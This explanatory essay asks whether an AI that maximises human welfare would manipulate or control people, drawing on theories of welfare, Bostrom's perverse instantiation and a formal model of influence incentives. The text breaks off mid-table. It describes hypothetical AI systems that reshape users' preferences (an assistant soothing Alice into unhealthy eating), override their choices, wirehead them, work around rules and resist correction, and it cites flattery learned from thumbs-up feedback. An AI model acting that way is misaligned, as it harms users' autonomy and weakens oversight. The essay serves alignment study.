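# Would an AI that optimises human welfare manipulate or control people? Arguments, definitions and measurements

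## The question and the concepts it needs

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act in line with what people want, ask whether a system built to improve people's lives would manipulate or control them. Such a system can raise its score by changing the world to suit people, but also by changing people so that they are satisfied with the world as it is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system which simply maximises the satisfaction of people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. A related worry is that a system with a good estimate of what benefits people might score higher by deciding for them than by asking them.

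Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the worry with an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily, which includes refusing any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard her earlier request and order fast food. So far this is an old puzzle about promises to oneself, and the assistant did not cause it. But in the example, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. The assistant therefore scores best by ignoring her original request and supporting a routine of unhealthy eating, which leaves Alice truly satisfied.

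By the end of the story, Alice endorses what happened to her, though at the beginning she might have found it horrifying and called it manipulation. The result follows from the quantity the developers chose to maximise and from the fact that Alice's worries were easier to change than her habits. It doesn't require the assistant to intend anything or the developers to mean harm.

### Serving, informing, reshaping, overriding

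From here on, a preference is a person's ranking of options or outcomes, whether she states it, shows it in her choices or would hold it on reflection. Influence is any change, good or bad, that the AI system causes in a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. We can use these two terms to distinguish four things that Alice's assistant could do.

The system could serve Alice's preferences by taking what she wants as given and acting on it. It could inform them, for instance by explaining what a weekly burger does to someone with her condition and leaving the ranking to her. It could reshape them so that she comes to want something else, for instance by soothing her until she no longer cares about her health. Or it could override them and block the order whatever she says. A system that can reliably override people has control over them, meaning that it can decide what happens to them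 whether or not they agree. Control can be benevolent. It differs from preference shaping because Alice may want the burger for the rest of her life and never get it. OpenAI draws a similar line with the phrase "guiding—not deciding" when describing how ChatGPT should treat people who face personal challenges.

The four are harder to tell apart in practice than in a list. If the assistant refuses Alice's fast-food order, it follows her first instruction and overrides her second. How to classify the refusal depends largely on whether she can take the first instruction back. If she can change the setting tomorrow morning, she has used the assistant to bind herself for an evening, as people do with alarm clocks and savings accounts. If she can't, the assistant has a power over her that she no longer shares.

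The line between informing and reshaping is also blurred, because "soothing" could work in several ways. The assistant might persuade Alice that her test results are harmless, which changes a belief, or bring her to care less about living to eighty, which changes a preference in the narrow sense. Carroll and colleagues do not separate the two. They use "cognitive state" to mean everything in a person that affects how she evaluates what happens, including beliefs and emotions. They do this because developers' techniques for learning what people want rely on feedback, which mixes preferences with moods, appetites and mistakes. They concede that it would be odd to call it a change of preference when someone learns a new fact, or turns down breakfast because she has just eaten. But separating the parts requires further judgements, for example about which beliefs count as correct. A good deal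 of evidence about AI and "preference change" has the same ambiguity, so it cannot by itself show whether a system changed what people want or only what they believe.

Influence also has to be judged against a point of comparison, since Alice's tastes might have changed without any assistant. The usual choice is the inaction baseline, which is how her preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. Influence is not objectionable in itself, since people often use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change.

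### What counts as welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes welfare from health, which may be one part of it, and from moral goodness, since giving to charity can be admirable without being good for the donor. Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three types, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

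Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person whatever experiences she most valued without any of the events in them happening.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, even if she feels nothing when she gets it. Versions differ over whether the wants that count are her present ones, those of her whole life, or those she would still have if she were fully informed.

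According to objective list theories, certain things such as knowledge or friendship are good for a person, and not simply because she enjoys or wants them. Some philosophers put autonomy on the list, by which they mean living one's own life in an informed and reflective way.

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a broader classification, and the Stanford entry itself treats the three-way division as partly an accident of history. The division is still good enough to sort the arguments about AI, because the three families judge Alice's case differently. A hedonist counts her contentment in the assistant's favour, at least until her health fails. A desire theorist has to say which version of Alice has the desires that matter. Someone who counts autonomy as part of welfare can object to the soothing even if it made her permanently happier.

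According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications, so one can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalistic interference with how they live. A human adviser can know what would benefit Alice and still follow a separate rule against imposing it on her. A machine instructed only to maximise welfare has no such constraint unless its designers add one or autonomy already counts heavily within the welfare it maximises.

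### Optimisers and their strength

An objective is the quantity that an AI system is built or trained to make as large as possible. An optimiser is a process that searches possible courses of action for those that score highest on an objective. In many current systems, most of the searching happens during training, when a procedure tries behaviours, scores them and adjusts the system towards the better-scoring ones. An AI described as maximising satisfaction, such as Alice's assistant, may therefore plan ahead to produce satisfaction, or merely repeat behaviours that produced it in training.

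A system's strength matters because influencing someone has what Carroll and colleagues call an opportunity cost. While the system works on changing a person's preferences, it gives up the reward it could have earned by satisfying the ones she already has. It has an incentive to influence her only if the eventual gain exceeds that loss. A weak assistant has a poor model of Alice and cannot plan across many conversations. Its attempts to soothe her would mostly fail, so it scores better by bringing her what she asks for. A strong assistant can find the few remarks that work and then benefit from them for years. The same objective can therefore produce a helpful product at one level of ability and a manipulative one at another.

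Carroll and colleagues make part of this precise through the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps that a system takes into account. During training, a system cannot carry out a kind of influence that takes more steps than its horizon. However, clickbait works in a single step, so even a recommender with the shortest horizon can have an incentive to use it, and a longer horizon may remove that incentive because users who feel cheated trust the recommendations less. Their analysis concerns horizon rather than persuasive skill, but by the same reasoning, greater skill should also make influence easier. The good behaviour of a weak system is then poor evidence about how a strong one would behave with the same objective.

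### The stand-ins for welfare

*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a formal treatment of how AI systems change preferences, takes a person's true experienced well-being as the target but adds that nobody can observe it directly. The system has to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language, all of which its own actions can affect. Economists long ago found that pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so welfare economics came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences and to infer those preferences from choices. A recommender system that counts clicks applies much the same idea.

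Several stand-ins are in common use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) generally use engagement, such as clicks, as the reward. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) lists others used in its industry, including dwell time, likes and answers to questionnaires. For language models, the usual signal is a rater's choice of the best response from a set of candidates, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. OpenAI has also used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

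In *Position*, a paper that calls for language models optimised for long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that it is difficult to train directly on the outcomes people care about, because these arrive late and are hard to observe at scale. Approval arrives after every message, so training drifts towards it. They imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply wins each comparison, but over several weeks these replies delay an honest look at the situation, and no single rating reflects that delay.

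A stand-in can come apart from welfare in two quite different ways, and the difference affects almost everything that follows.

In one, the person doesn't change, but the signal mismeasures what she wants. For example, she clicks on what tempts her and later regrets how she spent the evening. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work by Anwar and Hardt which shows that recommenders can steer users to options with high engagement and low satisfaction. *Bonsai* (2025), a study of social media feeds, notes that most platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, although people who deactivate their accounts for research report improved well-being. GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025 looks like a similar case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery after an update to too much focus on short-term feedback, and Willison (2025)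 quotes a follow-up in which the company identifies a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one contributor. Better measurement helps in such cases. Questionnaires, for instance, appear to track users' preferences more closely than clicks do.

In the other case, the signal is accurate, but the person has changed. This is Alice's situation, and a more accurate satisfaction meter would not help her, since she really is satisfied. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) states that where a system can alter the intensity or ordering of people's preferences, their engagement and purchases no longer provide independent evidence of their welfare. The greater the system's influence, the more one needs outside checks, such as reversibility and separate measures of well-being. The same problem affects one remedy that Anderson and colleagues propose, training on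 conversations that end in lower regret, because an assistant can lower regret by soothing the user. They also want explicit limits on manipulation and want users to keep the ability to overrule the model.

Most experiments in this area train and test systems on stand-ins for welfare (clicks, ratings and reported satisfaction) because those are the signals that exist. If a chatbot flatters people because a thumbs-up is a poor measure of their welfare, the finding is a reason to distrust thumbs-up ratings, and a system with a true measure of welfare would have no such incentive. The finding is more worrying if the chatbot scores well because people's standards have shifted to fit it, since the incentive to shift them might remain however much the measure improved. Whether it would remain depends on which theory of welfare is right. Carroll and colleagues lean towards the pessimistic reading.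 Even for systems designed solely with users' welfare in mind, they see no clear way to avoid undesirable influence while keeping the systems capable, and commercial pressure adds to the problem.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether an AI has an incentive to influence people depends on its objective, on how people can change and on what the system can do. In a simple enough setting, one can work out the answer on paper, as Carroll and colleagues do with a formal model of an AI that can alter how people evaluate its actions. By their strict standard, an objective creates an influence incentive only if every best policy for it changes people's evaluations from what they would be if the AI did nothing.

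Mathematics does not settle which kinds of influence are wrong. One paper gives two examples with the same structure and the same numbers. In one, a system shows a man conspiracy theories until he wants more of them. In the other, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise until she is glad of the nudging. Yet intuitions about the two examples are at least partly opposed. Philosophers also disagree about which feature makes influence manipulative.

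An AI's use of manipulative techniques and its effect on people must be measured separately, because a chatbot may flatter constantly without influencing anyone, while a single plain sentence may influence many people. Neither measurement shows whether a system has an incentive to influence people, since it may do so by accident, or have the incentive but lack the ability to act on it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Philosophical argument can show what a theory of welfare implies, given its premises. Formal models can prove that an incentive exists under stated assumptions, but not that real people fit those assumptions. Conceptual analysis helps clarify which kinds of influence are wrong. Experiments on AI systems without human participants show what the systems do, and experiments with human participants show how much people change. Studies of deployed products cover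 real use but seldom allow a clean comparison with what would have happened without the product. Surveys record what people say they would accept.

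## The philosophical argument from theories of welfare

The worry about Alice's assistant applies to any system that maximises welfare, and it is easier to test when laid out in steps. W stands for welfare, whichever theory of it is correct.

1. The system takes whichever course of action produces the most W.
2. How much W there is depends on people's minds as well as on their circumstances.
3. The system can change people's minds.
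4. In some situations, changing minds is the cheapest way to raise W, so the course of action that produces the most W includes it.
5. Therefore, in those situations, the system changes people's minds.

The premises imply that the AI would influence people, but not that it would manipulate them. That further conclusion requires some of the easiest changes to be objectionable. This seems likely, since under the premises the AI would choose between an honest explanation and well-timed flattery only by how much W each produces. The argument also doesn't establish how often the AI would do this. Premise 4 would be true even if reshaping people were worthwhile in only one conversation in a million.

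Researchers have proposed welfare as a goal for AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for systems that actively help people flourish, just as public health has to promote health as well as prevent disease. How strongly the argument applies to such systems depends mostly on premise 2, because theories of welfare differ on which facts about a mind matter, and at what time.

### Hedonism

If welfare is pleasure, premise 2 holds in its strongest form. Circumstances matter only as causes of pleasure, so an hour on a drug is worth as much as an hour with old friends if it feels as good.

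Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, asked what an extremely capable machine would do if its goal came from a moral theory. For the goal of maximising pleasure, they drew on neuroscientific work suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" which certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine with good enough drugs or surgery could add the gloss to everything a person feels, or restructure her brain so that a single experience, such as lying still on the ground, receives the maximum amount. If the programmers had defined pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in any mind, the machine might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds instead. Telling it to minimise suffering would be no safer, because it could do that by painlessly killing everyone.

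In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) also uses happiness as his example of a value that a programmer might want a machine to promote. He calls the general problem perverse instantiation, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers did not foresee and would reject. The philosopher John Danaher goes through Bostrom's examples in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres.

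Bostrom accepts that such a clever machine might know that nobody meant this. But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers intended, so "the AI will care about what we meant only instrumentally". Danaher notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think this argument assumes one particular style of AI design.

The grins and the electrodes are different kinds of failure, though. A grin is only a poor proxy for happiness. If hedonism is true, a person with electrodes in her pleasure centres has a great deal of what makes a life go well, and the programmers got what they should have wanted. Anyone who still finds the outcome perverse must think either that hedonism is false or that something matters besides welfare.

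Nozick's experience machine is the usual argument against hedonism. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) tries to remove the practical reasons for refusing to plug in. Users can choose from a large library of lives, they come out every two years to select the next two, and nobody needs to stay outside to look after others, who can plug in too. He expects people to refuse anyway, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had done them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that human beings did not make. He also imagines a "result machine" that would bring about in the world whatever its user would have brought about. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. That objection would also apply to an AI that never deceived anyone but made every decision on people's behalf.

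According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), hedonism implies that the experience machine would make a person's life go better. Some hedonists accept this, and the thought experiment is only as strong against them as the intuitions behind it, which researchers have since tested in surveys. Nozick asks readers who would plug in to check whether their first impulse was to refuse, before they accepted the theory's conclusion.

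His subjects also choose whether to connect. A system that maximises pleasure has no reason to ask them unless asking adds to their pleasure. If someone would refuse, the system may produce the most pleasure by connecting her anyway, or by first changing her attitude to such machines.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that combining concern for people's pleasure with respect for their wishes would be stable. Byrnes works on safety plans for AI whose motivation loosely resembles the sociable side of human motivation. One ingredient would be a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. He thinks this desire by itself would lead an AI with no selfish motive to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or perhaps to kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to yield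 as much pleasure as possible.

The other ingredient would be something like pride in following social norms and respecting other people's preferences. Byrnes worries that this pride will eventually fail to restrain the AI, because the AI can still reach hedonium more slowly by gradually shifting the norms, perhaps without intending to. Suppose, for example, that norms today permit heavy sedation only for the dying. The AI makes a reasonable case for extending it to people in chronic pain, then to people with severe depression, and then to anyone who asks. It follows the current norms at every step, though its own earlier arguments helped to form them. Its desire for pleasure stays fixed while the norms change, so that desire determines where the process ends.

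Byrnes does not claim to have proved this, and says that maybe it would be fine. He is writing about a kind of AI that nobody has built, and he declines to comment on language models. His story also depends on other people not pushing the norms back as fast as the AI moves them. Still, two obvious fixes seem weak to him. An AI could learn from human judgment which interactions are good, but human judgment can drift too. It could also have a desire not to manipulate anyone, but people who become skilled at influencing others tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership, and an AI might similarly see its influence as helpful counsel.

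The argument also applies to a more sophisticated hedonism. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) describes preference-hedonism, on which one state of mind is better for a person than another if he prefers it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, and on this view he was better off for it. But thinking clearly is better for him only as long as he prefers it, so if a system removed that preference, euphoria would become the better state for him.

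### Satisfying desires by changing them

Desire theories tie welfare more closely to what actually happens in the world. On the version that Parfit calls the Success Theory, all of a person's desires about her own life count. If she wants her friends to be honest with her and they are not, her life goes worse even if she never finds out. An experience machine would therefore fail to benefit most people. But on a simple desire theory, a system that changes a person's desires to match the world does as much for her welfare as one that changes the world to match her desires.

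Muehlhauser and Helm think that a powerful machine would probably fulfil people's desires more completely by rewiring them to find complete satisfaction in lying quietly on the ground than by building a utopia around the desires they have now. They argue that people's current desires can't all be satisfied, because an individual's preferences are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict, as when two people both want to win the same election. Rewiring would remove both obstacles. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned of an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

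Stuart Armstrong describes the same incentive in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. If a system gets credit for satisfying whichever preferences a person agrees she has, it has reason to get her to agree to those it can most easily satisfy. It might turn her into a fanatic for one convenient goal, or into someone who agrees to anything it suggests.

Parfit described a case in 1984 that closely fits this worry, though it doesn't involve AI. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. This desire will become painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour, but you will always have a supply of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, and the rest of your day goes on as before. You don't want to become an addict, and you will always regret having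 become one.

A "summative" desire theory adds up all of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. On this theory, the injection benefits you. You satisfy a very strong desire every morning, and these thousands of desires outweigh your one lasting desire not to be an addict, which is fairly weak because the inconvenience is small. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible. He considers ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony would also prefer not to have the desire that it stop, so this change would exclude that desire too, even though agony is clearly bad for her.

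Parfit's own solution is to count only "global" preferences, which are about the whole of a person's life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction both before and after the injection, so the global theory gives the right answer. However, it does so only because the drug in his story doesn't change your view of your life. A benefactor could change that view too, so that you no longer regretted the addiction. This is what happened to Alice, whose assistant changed her overall attitude to her health as well as her appetite for burgers.

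This gap matters in practice because a developer might well score a system by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from the global desire theory. If so, life-satisfaction scores would rule out Parfit's drug only as long as respondents still regretted it.

Real preferences also adjust to circumstances without anyone planning it. The political theorist Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He argued that they form without the person noticing, unlike deliberate efforts to want only what one can have. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people in lasting poverty may come to take pleasure in small mercies and so appear well off if one measures only satisfaction.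 The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a related argument about women in India who did not complain of conditions they had never learned to think of as unjust.

Poverty and custom produced these adapted preferences slowly and unevenly, but a system that maximises satisfied desires could produce them on purpose. If a village had no clean water, the system could drill a well or get the villagers to stop minding, and a simple desire theory gives no reason to prefer the well. Still, we can't discard every adapted preference. Someone who loses a leg and after some years values different activities has also adapted, and most people would count her contentment as real. Elster's approach suggests counting only desires with an acceptable history. This would block the argument, because desires produced by manipulation would no longer count. But a desire theorist would then need an independent account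 of which histories are acceptable, including what counts as manipulation, before she could define welfare.

### Whose desires, and when?

A less demanding repair is to count only those of a person's desires that date from certain times. Some of these restrictions work much better than others.

The argument is just as strong if we count the desires she will have in the future, and Carroll and colleagues have proved for a formal model that long horizons favour this kind of influence. There are still good philosophical reasons to count future desires. Krister Bykvist, in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), considers someone who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Bykvist concludes that whether a person should choose a life doesn't depend on how he would have felt about it if he had never led it. Parfit reaches a similar result from a choice between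 a party and an evening with *King Lear*. He would be glad of either decision afterwards, so he suggests that the better evening is the one he would be gladder to have chosen. Both proposals are meant for people who have to take their future attitudes more or less as they come. If an AI can choose those attitudes, then by the same rules it should produce whichever life its owner can most easily be made to love.

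If the system counts only the desires Alice has when it starts, it gets no reward for changing her desires, because satisfying the new ones would not count. That date has to stay fixed. If the system checks her current desires each morning and plans for all future mornings, it is counting future desires again. But with a fixed date, when Alice is sixty the system would still be acting on what she wanted at thirty, including anything she would by then regard as a mistake.

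A theory could count past desires alongside later ones, and Parfit gives a reason to do so. He argues that a man who wanted above all to be a good parent has had a worse life if his mistakes ruin his children's lives after his death. Alice's original wish to stay healthy could therefore still count against soothing her. In a summative theory, however, decades of new desires can outweigh a few old ones, as they did in the example of the addictive drug.

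In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide by a weighted average of her past, present and future values. If an AI follows this rule, the strength of its influence incentive depends on the weights. Suppose that reshaping Alice's values lowers her earlier self's satisfaction by 10 points and raises her later self's by 30. If the earlier self has weight *p* and the later self has weight 1 − *p*, reshaping her raises the weighted average whenever 30(1 − *p*) is greater than 10*p*, or when *p* is below three quarters. The designer could choose a higher *p*, but the weight needed to remove the incentive rises with the gains the system can produce for the later self.

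Finally, one can count only informed desires. Parfit quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered defining a person's good as what he would now want if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of his options. A system could then gain nothing by lying to Alice about her test results, because a desire that rests on a false belief would not count. It could still change what she cares about in ways that no further information would undo. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics and prefers counting grass anyway. If his informed desires decide what is good for him, counting grass is good for him, and a system could easily benefit people by giving them similar desires. For this reason among others, Sidgwick gave up the informed-desire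 account and required desires to be in harmony with reason.

### Idealised reflection

Informed-desire theories protect people from reshaping only if they idealise the desires a person had before the system influenced her. In Peter Railton's version, from the 1980s, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend such theories as a basis for machine ethics. They point to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a self-improving AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", so far as their wishes would then agree.

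If the AI extrapolates from people as they are at the outset, W does not depend on what the AI later does to their minds, so premise 2 fails in the sense that the argument needs. Muehlhauser and Helm add that extrapolation allows for moral progress, which a list of present desires would prevent, and that it might resolve contradictions within a person and some disagreements between people.

They also acknowledge that nobody has specified the procedure, decided whose values go into it or shown how far different people's values would converge. The preferences it would start from are also unreliable. In one experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

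The most important doubt here is whether reflection has a single result even for one person. Byrnes asks whether someone would go mad given unlimited time to think, and for what share of the population ideal reflection would lead to true beliefs. The result might also depend on the order in which a person considers things. Suppose a woman is deciding between a religious vocation and a career in medicine. If she spends the first year of her imagined reflection in a convent, she comes to see the career as vanity, but if she spends it on a hospital ward, she comes to see the convent as a retreat from people who need her. A system that chooses the order also chooses the result, and it can pick whichever result is easiest to provide. It would then have an incentive to influence her through the very procedure meant to remove that incentive. The system could average over many orders, or act only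 on the conclusions they all share, but each of these rules needs its own defence, and the shared conclusions may be few.

If ideal reflection led to a single result, idealising people's desires might reduce an AI's incentive to manipulate them but strengthen the case for overruling them. An AI that is confident about what Alice would want after ideal reflection has no need to change her mind and little reason to wait for her agreement. Byrnes raises this concern too, asking whether such an AI would still accept correction from the people it serves.

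### Objective lists and the price of autonomy

On an objective list theory, manipulation can lower welfare directly. Parfit's list of things that may be bad for a person includes being deceived, being manipulated and losing one's liberty. He explains that the Success Theory counts deception as bad for people because they don't want it, whereas on the list theory, its being bad for them is the reason they don't want it. If manipulating Alice were bad only because she objects, an AI assistant could remove the harm by removing her objection. On the list theory, the harm would remain even if she became content with being manipulated.

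But if a harm only subtracts from total welfare, a maximiser will still cause it when the gains are large enough. Suppose that Alice's welfare is the sum of points for health and points for autonomy. If the assistant explains the risks and leaves the choice to her, she eats slightly better and gains 4 points of health. If it plays on her fear of hospitals, she changes her diet completely and gains 10 points of health but loses 3 of autonomy. The net gain is 7, so the assistant manipulates her. The designers could raise the deduction for manipulation to 7 points, which reduces its net gain to 3 and makes honesty the better option. But if her condition is more serious and both health gains double, honesty is worth 8 points and manipulation is worth 13. A large enough health gain can outweigh any finite deduction, and a capable system will also look for milder forms of manipulation that reduce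 autonomy by only a point or two.

A defender can reply that autonomy carries overriding weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a similar structure, in which a soul must choose between eighty years of human life and the life of an oyster, which has only faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lives. Similarly, perhaps no improvement in Alice's health could make up for a serious loss of autonomy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* takes a more moderate position. It proposes a theory of value that is "agency-preserving" and "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", which means that gains elsewhere do not make up for a loss past a critical point.

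Giving autonomy absolute priority over other goods has awkward results. Almost anything an assistant tells people has some small chance of swaying them unfairly. Under absolute priority, that chance outweighs any amount of health, so the assistant might have to keep quiet about a dangerous symptom. A threshold avoids this but allows smaller losses of autonomy to be traded for other goods. Even with absolute priority, the system is still maximising autonomy, so it will manipulate one person if that stops a fraudster who is about to manipulate two others. A prohibition would forbid the system's own manipulation, whatever that manipulation might prevent.

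Parfit ends by suggesting that what is good for people may be a whole made of two parts, engaging in worthwhile activities and strongly wanting to do so, where neither part has much value alone. This would answer a common objection to list theories, that they seem to let something benefit a person even if it leaves her "utterly cold and uninterested" (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). One could treat autonomy similarly and multiply the other goods by it, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for full autonomy. A life without autonomy would then be worth nothing. But if manipulation cuts Alice's autonomy only from 1 to 0.7, her 10 points of health are still worth 7, compared with 4 if the system is honest. Requiring people to want the listed goods also gives the system a new reason to influence what they want. Once it has provided someone with knowledge and useful work, it can complete the benefit by making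 her enthusiastic about them.

Sen and Nussbaum's alternative, the capability approach, judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be. It correctly treats the villagers without water as badly off even if they have stopped minding, since they still cannot get a clean drink. This removes much of the reward for making people content with less. But some capabilities, such as confidence or the ability to plan, are mental, and a system might build them by means that a person would resent.

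*Positive Alignment* proposes combining the theories rather than choosing between them. It describes a virtuous cycle in which good character helps people achieve meaningful goals, and achieving them brings satisfaction and then happiness. This often happens in ordinary life, but the argument concerns the exceptions, where a system can produce satisfaction without the character or the achievements. A combined measure penalises this only if the missing parts are weighted heavily enough, so the arithmetic of Alice's diet applies here too.

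### Which premise to deny

Someone who wants to defend welfare as an objective for AI needs a different reply depending on the theory of welfare she holds.

| What welfare consists in | Premise to deny | Where the reply is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1, that the system simply maximises W | Needs a limit that does not come from welfare |
| Satisfied desires, including future ones | 1, for the same reason | As for pleasure |
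| Satisfaction of the desires people had before the system acted | 2, that W depends on minds as the system leaves them | Holds people to desires they may outgrow |
| What people would want after ideal reflection | 2, if reflection starts from people before the system acts | Fails if reflection has several possible results, and may invite control |
| A list that includes autonomy | 4, that changing minds is sometimes the best route, at least for manipulative changes | Holds only while the stakes are low, unless autonomy has overriding weight |

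Hedonists might prefer to deny premise 4 on practical grounds, because people who find out that a system manipulated them are miserable and stop trusting it. But this reply becomes weaker as systems get better at influencing people, and it doesn't apply to people who stay happy with what happened.

Making premise 3 false would require building an AI that is excellent at science but very bad at dealing with people. Byrnes has considered such an AI and thinks it would be hard to keep it that way, since a sufficiently capable AI would work out how people respond.

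The remaining option is to deny premise 1, which a defender can do whatever she thinks welfare is. She could have the system aim for enough welfare instead of the maximum. Danaher reports that Bostrom doubts this would help, because a system with a target will keep working to become more certain that it has met the target. Even a system that stops at 95 per cent certainty may get there by a method no human would have chosen, and aiming for enough welfare doesn't rule out using electrodes.

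A better way is to limit the methods the system may use. *Constructive Alignment* treats improving well-being as an optimisation problem whose constraints come from people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about how their own preferences may change. These constraints determine which policies are allowed, including how far the system may shift what someone wants or believes. Because the constraints are not weighed against gains in well-being, even a large gain in health can't justify breaking them.

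Muehlhauser and Helm are sceptical of such rules. They expect a powerful machine to treat any rule outside its goals as an obstacle to remove or get around, and they think a rule inside its goals would depend on vague words like "harm". The first objection applies mainly when a rule is added to a machine whose goals still favour removing it. If the system only ever chooses among permitted policies, and disabling the rule is not one of them, it gains nothing by looking for a way around the rule. The second objection is harder to answer. A rule against manipulation needs a workable definition of manipulation, and a rule based on meta-preferences must specify whose meta-preferences count and from what time, because the system can change those too.

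## A formal model of an AI that can change what people want

An AI that maximises welfare will change people's minds when that is the easiest way to raise its score. To work out when that is, we need numbers for how much each of its actions is worth to a person and a rule for how she changes in response. Carroll and colleagues presented a model for such calculations, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

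### A decision process with a changeable person in it

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that acts in a series of steps. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon H, the number of steps counted.

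The reward function in such a process never changes, so if it represents a person's evaluations, the model assumes that those never change either. A DR-MDP drops that assumption by adding a set of cognitive states, Θ, each with its own reward function. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. The whole model is ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩, where S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions and R is the set of reward functions.

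A single event can therefore have several scores. A person may judge it differently after she has changed, and she may also have views about situations in which her frame of mind would be different. For example, a sober person can have a firm opinion about what his friends should do with his car keys when he is drunk. The model includes all these opinions but does not specify which the system should act on.

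Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as what the best available technique for learning her wants would output if developers applied it to her in that state. They doubt that anyone could find a single true reward function that lies beneath her biases and moods and never changes. To find it, developers would have to either correct people's feedback for bias, which requires an accurate model of how human judgment goes wrong, or collect the feedback under ideal conditions that no real person can meet.

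The model defines the inaction baseline using an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. This policy produces a probability distribution over sequences of the person's cognitive states, and any policy that produces a different distribution influences her. An influence incentive exists only if every optimal policy influences her.

This definition also covers side effects. Suppose developers reward a system only for behaving unpredictably. Its best policy is to act at random. Random actions may well change people, so the objective creates an influence incentive even though the changes themselves earn the system no reward. Earlier researchers used narrower definitions that exclude such side effects. An influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense therefore does not prove that a system is trying to change anyone.

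### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob starts in a natural cognitive state, in which he strongly objects to such material. Showing it to him puts him in an influenced state, in which he wants more. If the AI does nothing, he returns to the natural state. Nothing else in the world changes.

Carroll and colleagues assign a payoff of −100 to the AI's first attempt and 100 to each later one. The payoffs for inaction below come from their appendix, which has an example about a personal trainer that they describe as mathematically identical to this one.

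| Bob's current cognitive state | Score for being shown conspiracy theories | Score for inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, meaning that Bob scores each step according to his cognitive state at that step. At the first step he is still his natural self, so he scores the conspiracy theories at −100. From the second step on, he has changed and scores them at +100. Over H steps, influencing Bob throughout earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10H.

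| Horizon | Total if the AI always influences Bob | Total if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
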